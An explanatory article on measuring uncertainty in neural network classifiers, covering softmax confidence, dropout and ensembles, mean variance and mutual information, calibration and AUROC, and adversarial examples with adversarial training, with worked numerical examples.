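# Measuring uncertainty in neural network classifiers: mean variance, related metrics, and their use in robustness training

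## What a classifier outputs and what doubt could mean

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Measuring uncertainty means attaching a number to each prediction that should be high when the predicted class is likely to be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear, and a diagnosis network that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Researchers also use uncertainty measures in training, often to make classifiers harder to fool.

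### From an image to a probability

Take a classifier for handwritten digits and give it a scan of a 1. The image enters as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$ for $C$ classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

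$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}$$

For simplicity, suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 5 for "1", 3 for "7" and 1 for "4". Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The predicted label is "1", the class with the largest probability, and that probability, 0.867, is the usual measure of the classifier's confidence. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Doubling all three logits doubles those differences, which keeps their order but raises the top probability to 0.982.

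Training gives some reason to treat these numbers as probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Averaged over the population of inputs, this loss is smallest when the outputs equal the true probabilities of each label. But a training set is finite, and a large network can classify nearly all of it correctly. Guo and colleagues point out that training can then still lower the loss by raising the network's top probabilities closer to 1, whether or not that confidence is justified on new inputs.

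### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a teapot has to divide all the probability among the digits. It could give each digit a tenth, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common family of networks tends to assign high probability to a single class when an input is far from the training data.

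A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each logit then changes along a straight line. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, one logit's lead over the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of its class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

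Pixel values have a fixed range, so a theorem about inputs of unlimited size does not directly cover images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured a network's confidence on images. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its top probability averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. A top probability of 0.800 would still look fairly sure on a familiar picture. They also scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels back into the legal range. The top probability still exceeded 0.95 on 99.9% of the resulting images.

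Dividing all logits by a constant does not solve this, because the gap between them still grows without limit. A different architecture can solve it. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, give almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network and adds an extra output class designed to dominate the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

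### Two sources of doubt

A prediction can deserve doubt for different reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a handwritten digit may be so unclear that careful readers would split evenly between 1 and 7. More training data would not resolve this, because the information is missing from the image, so the best possible output is a probability of about one half for each digit.

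Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The picture may be sharp, but the network was not trained on birds. Adding bird pictures and a bird class to the training data would remove the uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. The distinction is less firm than the two examples suggest, because *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that which uncertainty can be reduced depends on what one counts as knowledge.

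A single softmax vector is not enough to distinguish these cases. The careless digit may get an even split between two classes, but so may a strange shape if its logits for those classes happen to be equal, and another strange shape might get 0.99. Repeated predictions can provide more information, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps and passed the twelve images through a small network trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For each image they ran 100 passes with some units randomly switched off. On the middle images, the softmax output for a class could land almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single pass might have returned a confident 5 with no sign that other passes would disagree.

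### Obtaining several predictions for one input

The random switching in that experiment is dropout, which began as a training technique. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) describes the standard form, in which every training step sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, often 0.5. This discourages the network from memorising its training examples. After training, all units stay on and their outputs are multiplied by $1-p$ to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on after training. It runs the same input through the network $T$ times, with a new random choice of units each time, then keeps the $T$ probability vectors and averages them.

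Gal and Ghahramani gave this procedure a Bayesian justification. Bayesian inference averages predictions over a probability distribution on all possible weights, called the posterior, which reflects both the training data and prior assumptions. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for neural networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every layer of weights amounts to fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. In the simpler distribution, columns of the weight matrices are randomly set to zero, and each pass draws one set of weights from it. The derivation does not establish how close the approximation is in a given network. Their own digit network also did not match the derivation's setup, because it used dropout before only one late layer, as was usual for image networks.

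In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas practitioners often fix the dropout rate before training. They found it more natural to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights, which led them to try averaging networks that share none.

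To build a deep ensemble, one trains several networks on the same task, each with its own random starting weights and random order of examples, and averages their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default, each trained on the full data set. The older practice of giving each network a random resample made results worse in their experiments, probably because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and ordering are enough to lead the networks to different solutions, since the loss has many separate low points. The ensemble is an equally weighted mixture of the trained models and is not designed to approximate a posterior.

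Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles differ mainly in how much training they need. Both take $T$ forward passes per input, but Monte Carlo dropout needs one training run and one stored set of weights, while a deep ensemble of $T$ networks needs $T$ of each. For Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth curves and found that 10 already gave a reasonable estimate in a regression task. With enough hardware, the passes and the training runs can be done in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce computation.

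Both methods rely on the conjecture that the training data make the members agree near familiar examples but let them differ elsewhere, so that disagreement indicates a lack of knowledge. Neither method guarantees this.

The notation from here on is as follows. There are $T$ member predictions and $C$ classes, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to class $j$. The averaged prediction for class $j$ is

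$$\bar{p}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_{ij}$$

Averaging the members' outputs loses information about how much they disagree. The average is (0.5, 0.5) if two members both return (0.5, 0.5), and also if one returns (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Mean variance distinguishes these two cases because it measures how far the $p_{ij}$ scatter around $\bar{p}_j$.

### Inputs built to cause errors

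An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make the classifier err. The most common limit caps the change to each pixel at $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ is typically 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change that people hardly notice.

To find such an input, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction, in one step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

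$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it takes steps to increase the loss.

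Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to define what has become the standard defence. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images and their true labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, would justify this update if the loss were smooth and the attack found the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell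 steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that PGD seldom misses a much worse change that other gradient methods would find, though it does not rule one out.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack, with a stated limit on how much each input can change. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At $\varepsilon = 8$, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and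 45.8% under twenty. These early figures show why robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack, since each value is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst permitted change.

### Judging a score by its ranking and its calibration

An uncertainty score is useful for catching errors if wrong predictions tend to receive higher scores than right ones. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. Write $u^+$ for the score of a randomly chosen wrong prediction and $u^-$ for that of a randomly chosen right one. In the form that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives for confidence scores, turned round here for doubt,

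$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(u^+ > u^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(u^+ = u^-)$$

Suppose a classifier makes two wrong predictions, with uncertainty scores 0.6 and 0.3, and three right ones, with scores 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, all but 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means a perfect ranking. The same measure works for any two groups. When Hein and colleagues used top probability to separate CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850.

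Calibration asks whether the stated confidence matches the rate of success: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width, often 15, and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Imagine 60 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

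Guo and colleagues popularized this measure when they found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, compared with 4.9% for a much older and smaller network. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. It cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any predicted label. Wider testing has not supported the suspicion that larger and more accurate networks are generally worse calibrated. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 image classifiers and found that calibration worsens with size in some architecture families and improves in others.

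Galil and colleagues also give an example showing that good calibration and good ranking don't imply each other. Model A is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 on every prediction. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for correct and wrong predictions. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its confidence is off by 0.4 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.40, but its AUROC is 1 because every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. A user who can ignore the predictions at 0.4 would therefore avoid all of Model B's errors.

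AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing change of scale, such as squaring a set of positive scores, leaves AUROC unchanged. The same change can raise or lower the calibration error. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes, because a higher temperature lowers the top probability more for an input with many weak rival classes than for an input with one close rival. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC too.

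AUROC can be computed directly from a score such as mean variance, but ECE cannot, because it requires a probability of being right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if a score ranks inputs correctly by risk, some monotone function will convert it into calibrated probabilities. Finding that function requires labelled inputs kept out of training, and the resulting probabilities can be trusted only for new inputs of the same kind.

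## Mean variance over repeated predictions

Mean variance condenses a set of member predictions into one number for how much they disagree. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, take the variance of each class's probability over the members, then average over the classes:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\sigma_j^2, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_j)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_{ij}^2-\bar{p}_j^2$$

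The last form is convenient in practice, because a program can keep two running totals per class instead of storing every prediction.

With two members and two classes, the mean variance is zero if both members return (0.5, 0.5), because every probability equals its class average. The opposed pair from the previous section, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), has the same average, but each probability lies 0.4 away from it, so both class variances and their mean are 0.16. If the members return (0.98, 0.02) and (1, 0), the average is (0.99, 0.01), each probability lies 0.01 away from it, and the mean variance is 0.0001.

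The first pair of predictions expresses complete uncertainty about the label, yet its mean variance is zero. Mean variance measures only disagreement between members, so it does not capture uncertainty that all members share.

### Early use and the link to mutual information

Researchers used the variance of dropout predictions before anyone had explained why it should work for classifiers. In 2017, Leibig and colleagues evaluated it in a network that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images. *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (Nair, Precup and colleagues, 2018) reports that the variance in that study was useful for deciding which cases to refer to an expert. Also in 2017, Feinman and colleagues used the variance to detect adversarial examples. Smith and Gal called it "somewhat ad-hoc" and proposed that it works because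 it approximates mutual information, a measure of disagreement from information theory.

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members, where the entropy of a probability vector is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Written out class by class,

$$I = \sum_{j=1}^{C}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}-\bar{p}_j\log\bar{p}_j\right]$$

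Smith and Gal replace $\log p$ with the first term of its Taylor series around $p = 1$, which is $p - 1$. Each $p\log p$ then becomes $p^2 - p$. The $-p$ parts cancel, because the average of the $p_{ij}$ is $\bar{p}_j$, and the squares that remain are the class variances:

$$I \approx \sum_{j=1}^{C}\sigma_j^2 = C\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

Replacing $\log p$ with $p - 1$ is accurate only when $p$ is close to 1, which can be true of at most one class. At $p = 0.02$, the logarithm is −3.91, but $p - 1$ is only −0.98. For a class with a small probability, the later terms of the series shrink too slowly to be ignored.

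A better approximation expands around the averaged prediction. Vanslette (2023), in *Inferential Moments of Uncertain Multivariable Systems*, derives it for mutual information in general. The function $p\log p$ has first derivative $1+\log p$ and second derivative $1/p$, so

$$p_{ij}\log p_{ij} = \bar{p}_j\log\bar{p}_j+(1+\log\bar{p}_j)(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_j)+\frac{(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_j)^2}{2\bar{p}_j}-\dots$$

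Averaging over the members removes the linear term, because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term that survives gives

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\bar{p}_j}$$

The full series converges if no deviation exceeds the class's average probability. Since probabilities cannot be negative, this means no member gives a class more than twice its average. For two classes with average probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, both classes have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the formula reduces to $\sigma^2/(2q(1-q))$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses this form in a proof.

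The three pairs of predictions show where the approximations part:

| Member predictions | Mean variance | Summed variance (expansion around 1) | Expansion around the average | Exact mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.368 |
| (0.98, 0.02) and (1, 0) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 |

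In the second row, both approximations give 0.32, which is 13% too low. They agree because both average probabilities are 0.5, so dividing by twice the average means dividing by 1. In the third row, the summed variance is about 35 times too small, while the expansion around the average gives 72% of the exact value. This is reasonably accurate for a case at the edge of convergence, where 0.02 is exactly twice the average of 0.01.

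Mutual information weights each class variance by roughly $1/(2\bar{p}_j)$, whereas summed variance weights all classes equally. The weight is 1 for a class with average probability 0.5 and 50 for a class at 0.01. Compared with mutual information, mean variance therefore underweights disagreement about improbable classes. Smith and Gal's explanation works well when members split between likely classes, but poorly when they all favour one class and differ over how unlikely the others are.

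### Whether improbable classes should count for more

Mutual information need not be the standard. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, treat variance as a measure in its own right and derive it from the law of total variance. Let the label be a random draw: pick a member at random, then draw a class from its probabilities. The variance of the event "the label is $j$" splits exactly into two parts:

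$$\bar{p}_j(1-\bar{p}_j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})+\sigma_j^2$$

Sale and colleagues interpret the left side as total uncertainty about class $j$, the first term on the right as aleatoric uncertainty, and the second as epistemic uncertainty. For the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the split is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. For the pair in which both predictions are (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, so all of the uncertainty is treated as noise in the data.

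They also set out properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. One is that the measure should not change when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Variance has this property, but mutual information does not. For example, the predictions (0.98, 0.02) and (1, 0) differ by 0.02 in each class, as do (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), so both pairs have a mean variance of 0.0001. Mutual information is 0.0070 nats for the first pair and 0.0002 for the second. Sale and colleagues find even the direction of this change counter-intuitive, because measured uncertainty rises as the predictions move away from an even split. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves the same invariance for variance-based measures.

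The dispute between mutual information and summed variance is about how heavily to penalize errors in small probabilities. Mutual information is the expected reduction in log loss from knowing which member's probabilities are correct, and summed variance is the corresponding reduction in squared error. Log loss is infinite when a forecast gives probability 0 to something that then happens, so a disagreement between 2% and 0 is serious under log loss, though it hardly matters under squared error. In a diagnosis network, the 2% might be the probability of a rare and dangerous disease, and a user who cares about that disease has reason to prefer mutual information. Alternatively, Sale and colleagues propose giving each class variance its own weight before summing, so that classes where errors are more harmful count for more.

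Tests so far have found little practical difference between summed variance and mutual information. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks and measured how well each score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and shown handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.882 with summed variance and 0.895 with mutual information. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, it was 0.761 with summed variance and 0.760 with mutual information. Vanslette compared the two scores in a different task, choosing which of several on/off variables to measure next in order to estimate the others. He scored the choices by squared error, which should favour variance. Variance did better in five of six settings and worse in one, and the largest gap was about 1%.

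### Zero, the maximum and the number of classes

A single ordinary network always has a mean variance of zero, regardless of how sure it should be. With $T = 1$, the only prediction equals the average, and running the same fixed network again gives the same output.

The maximum follows from the second form of the definition. The summed variance equals the average over members of $\sum_j p_{ij}^2$, minus $\sum_j \bar{p}_j^2$. The first quantity is at most 1, which it reaches when every member puts all its probability on one class. The second is at least $1/C$, which it reaches when the average is spread evenly over the classes. Hence

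$$\hat{\sigma}^2 \le \frac{1}{C}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right) = \frac{C-1}{C^2}$$

The maximum mean variance is 0.25 for two classes, 0.09 for ten and about 0.001 for a thousand. A score of 0.08 is therefore moderate on a two-class task but close to the maximum on a ten-class one. To reach the maximum, the members must also divide equally among the classes. Five members can't do that with ten classes, so their highest possible score is 0.08.

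Mean variance depends on the number of classes, even if the extra classes get zero probability from every member. Suppose two members are each certain, one of class A and the other of class B. With only these two classes, the mean variance is 0.25. Adding eight classes to which both members give zero probability lowers it to 0.05, although the disagreement is the same. The summed variance is 0.5 in both cases, which makes it the better choice for comparing tasks. Within one task, either measure works equally well, because they differ only by a constant factor, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

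Variance is highest when members are certain and contradict each other. Complete ignorance is arguably a different case, in which every possible probability vector is equally plausible. For two classes, a probability uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12 (about 0.083), a third of the maximum. Some writers want a measure of epistemic uncertainty to peak in this case. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that variance does not, and regard the requirement as controversial.

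A small variance can also mislead because uncertainty measures have different scales. Nair and colleagues trained a network to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans and ran ten dropout passes per scan. The variance over the passes was very small even along the edges of lesions, where mutual information and predictive entropy stood out much more clearly. But when they combined the point scores into one score per lesion, the measures ranked the lesions in much the same order. A user who filters predictions by uncertainty therefore has to choose a separate threshold for each measure.

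### Errors from using few members

When the members are independent draws from a larger population of predictions, such as all possible dropout passes, the formula underestimates the population variance on average, because the members lie closer to their own average than to the population's. The expected result is $(T-1)/T$ times the population variance, which is half of it with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $T-1$ instead of $T$ removes this bias.

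The correction can push the mean variance above 0.25, the maximum for the uncorrected formula. For the pair of predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it doubles the mean variance from 0.16 to 0.32. If every input has the same number of predictions, the correction multiplies all scores by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. It matters when comparing scores computed from different numbers of predictions, such as those from an ensemble of five networks and those from fifty dropout passes.

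Mutual information has a similar bias, but no simple factor removes it. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each member left out in turn and estimates the bias from the changes. For a variance, the jackknife correction is equivalent to dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$.

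An unbiased estimate of the variance can still be noisy. If the predictions followed a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate would be $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$ times the true variance, or 71% of it with five predictions, 47% with ten and 14% with a hundred. The estimate can be even noisier for class probabilities. For example, if a network gives a rival class a probability of 0.9 in one pass out of twenty on average and 0 in the others, ten passes have a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of missing the rare outcome and giving an estimated variance of zero. With a hundred passes, the chance is 0.6%.

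*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) includes a small experiment in which the standard deviation took many more dropout passes to estimate well than the mean. The experiment used a regression network that predicts house prices and treated the result of 10,000 passes as the truth. A little over 100 passes estimated the mean more accurately than an approximate formula did, but even 500 passes estimated the standard deviation less accurately than the formula. These counts come from one regression task and do not carry over directly to class probabilities.

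A small ensemble also makes the score coarse. If five networks are each completely certain, the score depends only on how their votes divide among the classes, and there are only seven ways to divide them. A unanimous vote gives a summed variance of 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.32, and a three-to-two split gives 0.48, with no possible values in between. Christensen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for predictive entropy. Networks that are nearly certain produce scores close to these few values, so an ensemble of five very confident networks cannot make fine distinctions among the inputs it is uncertain about.

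The variance may also be too low because it leaves out other solutions that training could have reached. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that common approximations to Bayesian inference stay near one of the many possible solutions and so underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal make the same criticism of dropout. Adding passes makes the estimate of the spread more precise, but the spread still leaves out the other solutions.

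### Other quantities called variance

Several other numbers in this field are also called variance, and some of them have the opposite meaning:

| Quantity | What it describes | A high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance | Spread of class probabilities over several member predictions for one input | The members disagree |
| Variance output | The network's own estimate of the noise, from one prediction | The network expects noisy or ambiguous data |
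| Logit variance | Spread of one prediction's logits across the classes | The prediction is certain |
| Variance of the loss | Spread of the loss over many training examples | Some examples are much harder than others |

Nair and colleagues used both a learned noise variance and the variance over dropout passes. Their network has an additional output for the variance of the noise on its logits, which it learns during training without any labels for that variance. This learned variance was high along boundaries throughout the brain, including those between grey and white matter, which have nothing to do with lesions. They calculated the variance over dropout passes separately, after training. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) instead estimates a single predictive variance that is meant to cover both noise and lack of knowledge, and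 averages it over the network's outputs much as mean variance averages over classes.

Logit variance can be computed from a single prediction. The logits of 5, 3 and 1 from the digit example have a mean of 3 and a variance of 8/3, or about 2.7. Doubling them, which made the classifier more certain, raises the variance to about 10.7. When the logits are equal, their variance is zero and the classes are tied, so zero logit variance means maximal doubt. Mean variance is instead zero when the members agree, whatever their logit variance is. Two members that both return logits of 5, 3 and 1, for example, have a mean variance of zero.

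The variance of the loss measures how much the loss differs between training examples, not how much repeated predictions for a single input vary. If four training examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1, the mean loss is 0.6 and the variance is 0.75. A training objective that penalises this variance pushes the network to reduce the one large loss or to make the losses more equal in some other way.

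### Newer scores built on variance

Recent work tries to make better use of the members' spread, or to estimate it without running several members. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, compare each class's spread with its average probability. They compute the standard deviation $s_j$ with division by $T-1$ and form a weight between 0 and 1, which they call a gate:

$$\Gamma_j = 1-e^{-\bar{p}_j/(k_j s_j)}$$

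The constant $k_j$ controls how much weight disagreement between members gets. The earlier *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) used a single value chosen by the user, while Gillis and colleagues learn a value for each class during training. They multiply each member's probabilities by the gates, rescale the products to sum to one, and compute entropies from the rescaled probabilities.

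With $k_j = 1$, the pair (0.98, 0.02) and (1, 0) has gates of almost exactly 1 for the first class and 0.51 for the second, so the first member's 0.02 falls to about 0.01. The gate is therefore sensitive to disagreement about improbable classes, which barely affects mean variance, but it shrinks those classes. Gating does not change the pair with the strongest disagreement, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), because both gates are 0.59 and rescaling restores the original probabilities.

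Gillis and colleagues also propose a separate score that compares the gap between the two most probable classes with the members' spread on them. They reason that deciding whether to trust a prediction or pass it to a person depends on whether the leading candidates can be told apart, so disagreement about unlikely classes is irrelevant. Mutual information has the opposite weighting. They report that their score is competitive with information-theoretic scores and needs less computation than methods that compare every ordered pair of members. Those methods need 20 comparisons for five members and 2,450 for fifty, whereas the computation for means and variances grows linearly with the number of members.

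Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, do without repeated predictions. They start from the uncertainty in the trained weights and calculate how much of it reaches the output. If the weights change by a small amount, the output changes by roughly the gradient $\Delta$ of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by that change. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights, which describes how uncertain each weight is and how their errors go together, the variance of the output is approximately

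$$\Delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\Delta$$

$\Sigma$ is usually the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, divided by the number of training examples. The Fisher matrix measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, so tighter constraints and more data both reduce the variance.

Schmitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that has one weight, the yearly survival rate $\theta$ of a group of patients, and a user who wants the ten-year rate $\theta^{10}$. If 90% of 225 patients survive the year, the variance of the estimated yearly rate is 0.9 × 0.1 / 225 = 0.0004, a standard deviation of 0.02. The gradient of $\theta^{10}$ at 0.9 is 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.87, so the variance of the ten-year rate is about 3.87² × 0.0004 = 0.006. This gives a ten-year estimate of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08, without nine more years of follow-up or a second trained model.

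For a large network, the method requires about one gradient computation per input, while dropout and ensembles need $T$ evaluations. It can start from a network that is already trained, and it gives a nonzero variance for that single fixed network without sampling noise. The formula covers one output at a time, so a direct counterpart of mean variance would need a gradient for each class probability.

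The method's linear approximation holds only for small changes in the weights, so it describes the neighbourhood of one solution and does not capture the differences between separately trained networks. The number of entries in the full matrix $\Sigma$ is the square of the number of weights, so users have to approximate it, often by keeping only its diagonal. The proof that the result approaches the Bayesian variance as data accumulate also requires strong conditions on the model. Under milder assumptions, Schmitt and colleagues derive the same kind of formula as an approximation to the variance from leaving out single training examples or from retraining on random subsets. They tested the method on GraphCast, a neural weather forecasting system, and found quality similar to that of ensembles with less computation. Forecasts of rain and wind power are continuous quantities, so this result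 does not show how well the method ranks a classifier's predictions by uncertainty.

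## Other measures and what each one misses

Mean variance needs several predictions for each input, and it is zero whenever the members' predictions are identical, even if all of them are unsure of the label. Other scores avoid one or both of these limits. Some need only a single softmax vector, while others combine the same $T$ member predictions in a different way. They are all short formulas, so we can work out by hand what each one misses.

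### Scores from a single prediction

Let $p_{(1)}$ be the largest probability in a prediction and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. The four common scores, all written so that a high value means doubt, are

$$1-p_{(1)}, \qquad 1-(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}), \qquad -\sum_{j=1}^{C}p_j\log p_j, \qquad 1-\sum_{j=1}^{C}p_j^2$$

If the probabilities are correct, one minus the top probability is the chance that the predicted label is wrong. It ranges from 0 to $1-1/C$, which it reaches when all classes are equally probable. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, require a score for catching errors to rise strictly with the chance of an error. One minus the top probability always meets this requirement when the probabilities are correct, but the other three measures do not when there are more than two classes.

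One minus the top probability ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. A prediction of 0.6 scores 0.4 whether it has a single rival class at 0.4 or forty rivals at 0.01 each. A slight change to the image could easily alter the predicted label in the first case, but would be unlikely to in the second.

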